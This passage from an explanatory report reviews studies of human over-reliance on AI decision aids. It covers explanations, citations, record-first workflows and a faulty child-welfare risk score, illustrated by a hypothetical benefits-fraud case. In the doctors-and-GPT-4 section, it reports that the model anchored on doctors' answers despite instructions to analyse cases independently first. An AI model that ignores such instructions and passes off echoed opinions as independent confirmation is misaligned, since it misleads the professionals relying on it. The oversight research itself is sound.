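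The main experiment by Kim and colleagues shows the same trade-off with a later model. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong. They also picked questions that fewer than half of people get right unaided, which explains the low scores in the last column.

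| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Three links to sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations led people to agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links to the sources improved accuracy in both cases. Adding them to an explanation also improved it, by about 2 percentage points when Theta was right and 6 when it was wrong, so an agency that already shows explanations has a reason to add the sources. An agency that shows only the sources has reason to hesitate before adding explanations, since in this experiment they cut accuracy on Theta's mistakes from 32% to 23%. At these rates, adding explanations would still raise total accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time.

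Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations that were consistent. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation when they had no passages to check.

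Better models contradict themselves less often, so this clue will probably become rarer, and wrong explanations would then be harder to recognise from the text alone. But the manager's letter would contradict the score just as plainly, whichever model produced the score.

### Does anyone have to open the source?

Theta's links improved people's answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. Another 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. Overall, participants clicked on at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of response.

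When Theta was wrong, people got the answer right 19.5% of the time if they had no links, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 37.0% if they clicked. The gap suggests that reading the sources helps, but participants chose whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

The smaller gap, between 19.5% and 24.2%, is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may encourage people to think more slowly, but people who didn't click spent 1.08 minutes on each question, hardly longer than people who had no links. Part of the difference may be due to chance.

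Links also make an answer look more trustworthy. Several participants wrote that they found answers with sources more credible, and one called a lack of links a "red flag". When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong. Participants were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

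Citations can make an AI's answer seem credible even when the sources are poor. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, either because checking reduced their trust or because doubtful people were more likely to check. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list citations among the features that can make a language model look like an expert.

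A source is therefore a safeguard only if people read it, because reading it can show that the answer is wrong. Merely seeing that a source exists makes the answer more believable. Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding the truth. If officers never open a link to Lind's file, the link might only make them more comfortable with the score of 87.

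How often people open sources varies widely between studies. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened every document. The documents opened on the same screen, so checking them took less effort than following Theta's links to outside websites. Warren and colleagues also wonder whether fact-checking seemed more important to people than answering trivia. But they note that in an earlier study people clicked on links only about 7% of the time even when the questions concerned health, so high stakes alone are evidently not enough to make people check sources often.

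### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can also show people where to look in the source material. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

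In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether the drawn route crosses a wall is fairly quick. In a small maze, people can find the exit themselves about as easily as they can check the route.

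The format of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. These results fit the idea that people check when avoiding errors is worth the effort of checking.

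Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) generalize this idea, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It need not describe how the system worked. A passage from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm confirms the answer "Ulm", however the AI found it. By contrast, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive may accurately show how the AI reached its answer, but if the AI ignored the reviewer's final verdict that the film was terrible, the highlighted words won't show that.

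Fok and Weld support the claim with 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, that happened only three times, and in those cases people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. Some of those decisions are debatable, and someone else's might have produced a less clear pattern.

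Their argument also implies that neither an explanation nor the case record can fully verify a prediction about the future. A case file can show whether Lind's March payment was holiday pay, but not whether a defendant will be rearrested next year.

### What the explanation leaves out

Explanations made mistakes easier to catch in the maze experiments than they often do in casework. Every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly broke the rules, so anyone who followed the route carefully would find the mistake. By contrast, the explanation of Lind's score points to a genuine payroll entry, and an officer who checks that entry will find that it matches the explanation.

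Fok and Weld suggest a variation on the maze that is more like her case. Suppose a maze has three exits, and the question is which is nearest. The AI names one and draws a valid route to it. People can check that the route reaches the exit, but they still don't know whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would.

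Whether Lind has undeclared income is a question of the same type. The payroll entry shows that the bakery paid her in March, but an officer needs every document about the payment to judge what it means. An explanation that put the manager's letter next to the payroll entry would be easy to check and would expose the error. One that highlighted only the payroll entry could make the officer more likely to accept the error, because the officer would have checked the entry and found it correct.

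The software can select a letter like this only if it identifies the letter as relevant. In Lind's case it had the letter but barely used it. An agency could instead use a separate program or a simple rule to collect everything in the file that mentions the payment date or the employer. This would make the selection less dependent on the system that produced the score.

### Experiments with newer tools

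Two studies from 2026 tested tools that link each part of an AI's answer to what supports it. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses visits to a website (*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*). When users point at a figure in its answer, a panel shows which visits the software selected and what it calculated.

One of their examples shows why this can matter. A chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandon their visit between filling a shopping cart and starting to pay. The panel shows that 67.3% of all these users put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all visitors. Among those who had filled a cart, about 47% gave up. A manager who took 31.3% to be that rate would badly underestimate the problem.

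Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing the panels with computer code and with no explanation. In one, all the chatbot's claims were correct, and people rated them as more accurate with the panels than with no explanation. In the other, the researchers planted errors in some claims, and people rated the wrong claims as less accurate with the panels than with either code or no explanation. Both effects are desirable, whereas for Theta, ordinary explanations made wrong answers more convincing.

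The panels show the steps that the software carried out, so a manager might notice a wrong step, such as selecting the wrong country. They do not show the visits themselves, so a manager could not tell from the panels that half of the visits were missing from the data. The participants also only rated claims, and people who doubt a claim don't always act on their doubts.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, found that gap. They had 26 researchers edit language-model text about scientific papers. In one task, the text came with ordinary citations. In the other, the PaperTrail interface split the AI's answers into separate claims, matched them with evidence in the papers, and marked unsupported claims and points the answers had left out.

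The researchers who took part trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time, and some found the extra information cluttered and tiring to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that making people more cautious is not enough to change how much they rely on an AI.

That conclusion may be right, but the measure of reliance is crude. It counts how many characters differ between the AI's text and the final version. Correcting a wrong number changes two or three characters, while rewriting a paragraph for style changes hundreds. PaperTrail might therefore have helped people correct more errors without a noticeable change in this measure. A better test would be to plant known errors in the text and count how many people removed with each interface.

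## Should people see the record first, or not see the output at all?

In a record-first workflow, an officer reads Maria Lind's file and records a view, such as "no undeclared income, fairly sure", before seeing the software's score of 87. The main argument for this is that the score can't anchor a view the officer has already formed. The workflow also makes disagreement visible. If an officer sees the score first and suspends the payment, the agency can't tell whether the officer agreed with the score or gave in to it. If the officer recorded a view first, the log shows whether it changed. Over many claims, the agency also learns how accurate its officers are on their own and how far their mistakes overlap with the software's, which it needs to know to work out the ideal weights.

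But the officer still has to decide what to do about a disagreement. In the earlier calculation, the officer is right on 69.1% of claims, the software is right on 84.1%, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on 37% of claims, and the software would be right on 70% of those. An officer who always kept their first view would therefore be wrong in most disagreements.

### Reading the X-ray before seeing the AI's findings

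Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether the order matters with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI estimated the likelihood of every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then revealed the output and could revise what they had recorded.

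Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who read the case first. Most of the gap came from less urgent findings (76% against 65%). For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%.

The 60% threshold helps isolate the triangle's effect, since the AI's assessment of a finding is almost the same at 59% as at 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Those who read the images first reported 25% and 40%. They hardly changed anything after seeing the triangles, so most of their 15-point jump must reflect what was in the images. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect on the first group than the full 28 points.

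That influence both helped and hurt. These are the results for the findings on which experts usually agree:

| | Saw the AI at once | Read first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Across all findings, the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate. (These figures flatter everyone. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing at all would have scored 93%.)

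The radiologists who read first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They were protected from the AI's mistakes mainly because they ignored it. They also rated it as less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. To the researchers' surprise, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that a study of 19 people could easily have missed a difference.

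### Judging a defendant before seeing the AI's rating

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found almost the opposite problem. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. A fictional AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

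Half of the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own verdict without the rating on the screen. The other half gave their own verdict first and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. On the third case, the results were:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict correct | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's wrong rating | 43% | 34% |

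Judging first clearly protected people's own verdicts. But it made no significant difference when they acted on the AI's rating, and that step would decide a real case under this procedure.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 accepted the AI's wrong rating. Another 32 changed it to the correct one, and the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. Since 49 had started with the correct verdict, at least 17 gave it up. Many seem to have chosen a rating between their own and the AI's. That is understandable if they believed the AI was fairly reliable, and nobody had told them how often it was wrong.

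A second experiment, with 260 people and nine easier cases, gave similar results. When the statements suggested innocence and the AI was wrong, people who judged first put the defendant's guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who had seen the AI's rating. Once both groups had seen the rating, however, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three wrongly rated cases right.

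The veterinary radiologists kept to their first view, while many of these participants gave theirs up. Expertise may explain some of this difference, but so may the default answer on the screen. The radiologists' own diagnoses stood unless they changed them, whereas the participants in Spain had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so their own first judgment no longer counted. The studies differ in too many ways to establish the cause, but an agency that adopts a record-first workflow should consider whose answer the final screen shows as the default.

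People can also adopt AI advice only in part. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, compared experts' baseline estimates with the ones they gave after receiving AI advice. On average, the experts gave the advice a weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. They relied on it more under time pressure.

### Doctors and GPT-4

The software in these studies produced ratings, but a language model can also discuss the case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used one to compare the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google.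 They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which gave its own analysis and a table comparing it with their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources (the second group's first answers) | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better, a significant difference. They took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

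This would be expected when the AI is better than the doctors, because anchoring on a good answer helps. The trial had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about how each order performs when the AI is wrong. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers, a problem peculiar to chatbots. It did this even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of cases where it had received the doctor's answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it hadn't received any answers, its list contained all three diagnoses given by a doctor in the other group for the same case only 3% of the time. A doctor who takes such agreement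 as confirmation is partly counting their own opinion twice. The remedy is to have the AI give its answer before it receives the person's view, as the software in Lind's case does when it calculates a score before any officer opens the file.

### Making people wait or ask

A milder approach is to delay the output or give it only on request, without requiring a written judgement. Such measures, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions in an online experiment with 199 people.

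Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures on flavour and carbohydrate. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph and suggested replacing something else.

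Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. With the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then update their answer. The photograph was always on the screen.

| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
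| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without any AI. The designs made no difference to success across all questions, because people also lost some good advice. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the table implies that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion was shown at once, and about 67% with the forcing designs.

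The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Answering first may therefore be no better than a 30-second wait, which takes less effort, although the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people disliked the designs that helped them most, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. The claim rests mainly on correlations, in which people who trusted or liked the system less did better when it was wrong. The designs that made people think may also have annoyed them, but the correlations could also arise because people who distrust an AI for any reason tend to reject more of its mistakes.

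Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier task of finding the right ingredient.

### Examining the fingerprint before the suspect

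Forensic scientists have turned the record-first idea into a formal procedure. A fingerprint examiner compares a trace, such as a smudged print from a window, with reference material, such as a suspect's prints. After seeing the suspect's clear print, the examiner may notice matching features in the smudge that they would not have marked before.

Under linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, the examiner first studies the trace alone and documents its features, along with how sure they are of each. They see the reference print only after that. They may then revise the first analysis, but the procedure limits such changes and requires a record of them. If an examiner adds three features after seeing the suspect's print, a court can see from the record that they were added later.

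The same order makes sense when a computer searches a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. In an earlier study, Dror and colleagues slipped altered lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, changing where the true match appeared. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Documenting the trace first gives the examiner a fixed record to compare each candidate with. A laboratory can also shuffle the candidates and hide their scores, so the examiner doesn't know which one the computer ranked highest.

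Unlike the other record-first workflows, this procedure controls what happens after the person sees the output. The participants in Spain could replace a correct verdict with "medium" without giving a reason. A benefits agency could adopt the forensic rule and let officers change their first view only if they name the document, other than the score, that changed their mind.

### Second readers and concurrent readers

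Radiologists have long had to choose when to look at the marks that software puts on suspicious areas of a scan. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the whole scan without marks, then switches them on and checks each one. In concurrent use, the marks are there from the start, as the suggested ratings were in the mammogram experiment.

Second-reader use traditionally has a further rule that a mark may lead the radiologist to add a finding, but a missing mark is no reason to drop one. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 tumours unaided. The software marks 12 of the 20 missed tumours, and the radiologist accepts half of those marks, for a total of 86. If the radiologist follows the rule, a missing mark can't cause an omission error. But false alarms can also only increase, because the radiologist can't drop a finding just because the software didn't mark it.

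The veterinary radiologists who read first had more freedom. They made 70 revisions. In 47 of these they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in most of the rest they withdrew one that it hadn't flagged.

Concurrent reading avoids a second pass, which matters in a department with hundreds of scans a day. But the radiologist may look less carefully at unmarked areas, as happened in the eye-tracking study of mammograms described earlier, although overall accuracy still improved in that study. The better method therefore depends on how often the software misses something that a full first reading would have caught.

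### Showing the evidence without a conclusion

An agency could also withhold the AI's conclusion altogether. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) explains that most systems make a recommendation and then give reasons for it, while an evaluative system sets out the evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the choice to the person.

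In Lind's case, the screen might list the payroll entry for March under the heading "undeclared income", and the manager's letter and the absence of any later payment from the bakery under "no undeclared income". The officer would not see the 87, and so could not anchor on it or defer to it.

Holmberg and colleagues think this is better than asking people to judge before seeing a recommendation. They argue that someone who judges first is anchored to their own prediction when interpreting the AI's, and has to work backwards from the AI's conclusion to its reasons. But they point out that an evaluative system still gathers its evidence without the person, so it could leave out the manager's letter just as an explanation could.

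In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried a system of this kind on network security alerts. The system learned from past investigations which types of information were useful for which alerts, then suggested what to look at. It also showed evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending a classification. Thirteen people without security expertise classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. These results are encouraging for the assistant, but they don't show that leaving out the recommendation helped, because the study didn't compare it with the same assistant plus a recommendation.

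The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues is a closer test. Compared with a single AI explanation, AI arguments for and against each claim made people more accurate when the single explanation was wrong but less accurate when it was right. The AI was right 78% of the time, and people's overall accuracy was 69% with the two-sided version and 76% with the single explanation. If people's accuracy in each situation stayed the same, withholding the verdict would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time.

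### Letting the software decide the confident cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose nearly the reverse, letting the AI decide alone when it is confident and giving people the remaining cases. Two of the three also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, which found little benefit in giving radiologists the AI's predictions.

Their method starts from x, the AI's probability that a statement is true, which they adjust so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% are true. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. They then measure V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly after seeing x. The AI should decide where V(x) is lower than its own accuracy, and a person should decide where it is higher.

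In an experiment measuring how people's accuracy varied with the AI's stated probability, 1,501 people checked 30 statements each. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and a link to a Google search. People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people got 62% right. When it gave one below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

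A second experiment tested five ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

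Once the AI had decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its probability for the rest made almost no difference to accuracy, because an uncertain prediction adds little information. An agency that divided cases this way could therefore keep its officers from anchoring on the output by hiding it on the remaining cases, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Participants took about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But the loss of effort was too small to outweigh the value of the information, so the best policy was to show them the exact probability whenever they had to decide. Selective disclosure, in which the AI gives people a vaguer signal than it could, might still help where better AI makes people much less attentive, as in Dell'Acqua's model.

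Agarwal and colleagues also examined why people did worse than the AI when it was confident. They attribute nearly all of the gap to people's overconfidence in what they had found for themselves, and little to distrust of the AI. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. This is a risk for record-first workflows, because an officer who overrates their own reading of a file may be even less willing to change their mind after writing it down.

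Whether this division would help Lind depends on what a score of 87 means. If 60% of claims with that score involve undeclared income, the score counts as uncertain by this standard, and an officer would read her file. If 90% do, the software would suspend her payment and nobody would see the letter. Average accuracy could rise while people in her position lost their only chance to have a mistake corrected. The thresholds come from a fact-checking task in which all mistakes count equally, and an agency would have to measure its own V(x) with its own officers and files.

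### When judging first is worth the cost

The main drawbacks of a record-first workflow are that it takes more time, people cling to their first judgment, and they stop using some good advice. The extra time was modest in these experiments, but participants had to examine every case anyway. Reading every file first would be a much bigger change in an office where staff now read the file only when a score looks odd.

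The other drawbacks depend on how often the software is wrong. On findings experts usually agree on, the veterinary radiologists who read first lost 2 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 4 when it was wrong. At those rates, reading first improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. In the meal experiment, the break-even error rate for the forcing designs was about a fifth. Both figures are rough and come from noisy data, but much of the software agencies would want to buy is probably wrong less often than that.

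If wrongly following the software does three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the radiologists' break-even point falls from 33% to 14%. An agency might reasonably use a record-first workflow when officers are deciding whether to stop someone's income, and skip it when they are deciding whether to send a reminder letter. It could also use the workflow on a random sample of claims, which would be enough to measure how officers and the software compare.

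Officers would still need help with disagreements. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should examine them, but at the 37% rate in the earlier example, more than a third of all claims would need a second review. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) propose that the system do the arithmetic instead. In their prototype, which they have not yet tested, the person first estimates how likely the outcome is. The system then shows its suggestion and error rates, combines them with that estimate to calculate a new probability, and lets the person move a slider to see how much their own estimate affects the result.

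Suppose the software flags 80% of claims with undeclared income and 10% of honest ones. If an officer has read the manager's letter and puts the chance of undeclared income at 5%, the flag would raise it to 30%, and the officer would probably still pay Lind. If the officer started at 20%, the flag would raise it to 67%. The calculation assumes that the officer and the software assessed the claim independently. If the March payroll entry contributed to both the officer's estimate and the flag, the calculation counts that entry twice, and both results are too high.

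## What happens in public agencies when staff can see the file behind a score?

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker recommends whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, software has given the worker a risk score. A technical fault made many of the scores wrong in the first 17 months, but workers could still consult the underlying records, which were correct.

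*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether professionals follow a wrong score when they can also see the file. It uses data from a real child-protection hotline where a fault accidentally produced wrong scores, since showing staff wrong scores on purpose would be unethical.

### A faulty score at a child-protection hotline

The worker notes the allegation and can look up the family's earlier contact with child welfare, criminal records and other information about everyone involved. These records contain hundreds of items, which are hard to weigh consistently during a shift. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses them with two statistical models. One estimates the chance that the county will later place the child outside the home, and the other the chance of another report about the child. The software converts each estimate into a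 score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest one across both models and all the children in the report.

A supervisor makes the final decision. If any child scores 18 or more for placement outside the home, the software flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. Despite the name, workers can still recommend against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

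The fault occurred when the software fetched its inputs. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could look as though it had none. The researchers later recalculated the score that each report should have received and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. (A few differences had an innocent cause, such as a change in who the county thought had harmed the child.)

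In a second paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, give counts for 10,946 reports on which workers had a real choice. The displayed score was exactly right in only 22% of them. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though most of the errors were small. The flags fared worse:

| | Software displayed a flag | Software displayed no flag |
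|---|---|---|
| Corrected score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Corrected score did not call for one | 41 | 8,056 |

The software therefore failed to flag more than two-thirds of the reports that it should have flagged.

Workers had paid some attention to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but its choice of reports changed. After the launch, it investigated 71% of reports whose corrected score called for a flag, up from 58% before.

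Yet workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. If workers had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been the same. Among reports that should have had a flag, the county investigated roughly the same share whatever score the software displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

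The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among the families it investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they treated these families much like families who had correctly received the same score. The county investigated 57% of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. The lower rate may mean workers corrected some of the errors, but there were only about 41 wrong flags, so the margin of error on the 57% is around 15 percentage points either way.

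Fogliato and colleagues compared the wrongly flagged families with unflagged families whose corrected scores were similar. The flagged families had about two and a half times the odds of being investigated, and their investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that the flags caused commission errors. That explanation is plausible, though, because workers need a supervisor's approval to reject a flag and might follow one they doubt, like the doctors who fear being marked as overprescribers.

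### Did the records make the difference?

De-Arteaga and colleagues call the workers' continued access to the records a key contributing factor. Their data are consistent with that but can't establish it, because all workers had access both before and after the launch, and the study did not measure who opened which record.

The most obvious rival explanation is that workers relied on the call itself. If a teacher reports that a child has come to school hungry for three weeks, a worker may recommend an investigation despite a score of 12, without opening any records. Training is another possible explanation, because many of the workers had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

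The fault was also not random. It must have distorted scores most for families with a substantial history, because a false zero only matters if the true number is higher. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case. They also compared families with the same corrected score. The odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high for families whose original score was too low as for those whose original score was right, and the investigations more often led to services or a reopened case. So the families with understated scores seem to have been at higher risk than even the corrected score implied. The workers noticed something, but we can't tell whether they found it in the file or heard it on the phone.

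Opening a case is an imperfect test of whether an investigation was worthwhile, because it depends on the judgement of another official, who may have reacted to the same family history as the hotline worker.

An older natural experiment, described in both Allegheny papers, gave a more mixed result. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied Maryland courts, using human errors in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. But they became more lenient when a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, so having the defendant's case before them did not reliably keep judges from being influenced by an error.

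### Watching the workers

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Workers relied on the score less when they knew something about the family that the model did not capture. Their reliance also depended on what they believed the tool could do, on organisational pressure, and on whether they thought the tool was predicting the right thing.

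That last point makes it harder to say when a score is wrong. A low score can be an accurate forecast and still be a poor reason to leave a family alone, because the tool forecasts up to two years ahead, while a worker may be more concerned about whether a child is safe tonight.

During the observations, two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six and a half minutes. They had the call worker's report as well as the score, but little time to check hundreds of items.

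The hotline may also have used something close to a record-first workflow. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that call workers gathered information, assessed the risk and made a recommendation before running the tool. Kawakami and colleagues instead describe workers using the score to make their recommendation. If Cheng and colleagues are right, the order of work is another rival explanation for the corrected errors.

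Cheng and colleagues also estimate that relying on the software alone would have led to Black children being investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while workers using it reduced the gap to 9 points. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

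The workers' contribution looks smaller beside what they did before the tool arrived. Fogliato and colleagues give these investigation rates, with the software's share calculated as if it had picked the highest scores without changing the overall rate:

| Who decides | Reports involving Black children | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
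| Software alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Workers kept the software from widening the gap between groups, but the gap already present in their own decisions remained, even among families with similar scores. These figures do not show how large the gap should be. Children in one group may need more help, so a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate.

In late 2018 the county replaced the first version of the tool with one that dropped data on public assistance. Allegheny County's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool is still in use and supports professional judgement. Allegheny County DHS (2024) states that call workers always keep their discretion. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning investigation, reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

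### Adding a score to the file

A trial in Colorado came closer to a controlled experiment, but it varied access to the score rather than to the file. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The teams always had the allegation and the family's records. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20, which summarised past records they could mostly look up themselves. The workers knew that the score did not take the new allegation into account.

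The trial followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Teams investigated about 30% of reports in both groups, but children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. Their combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations.

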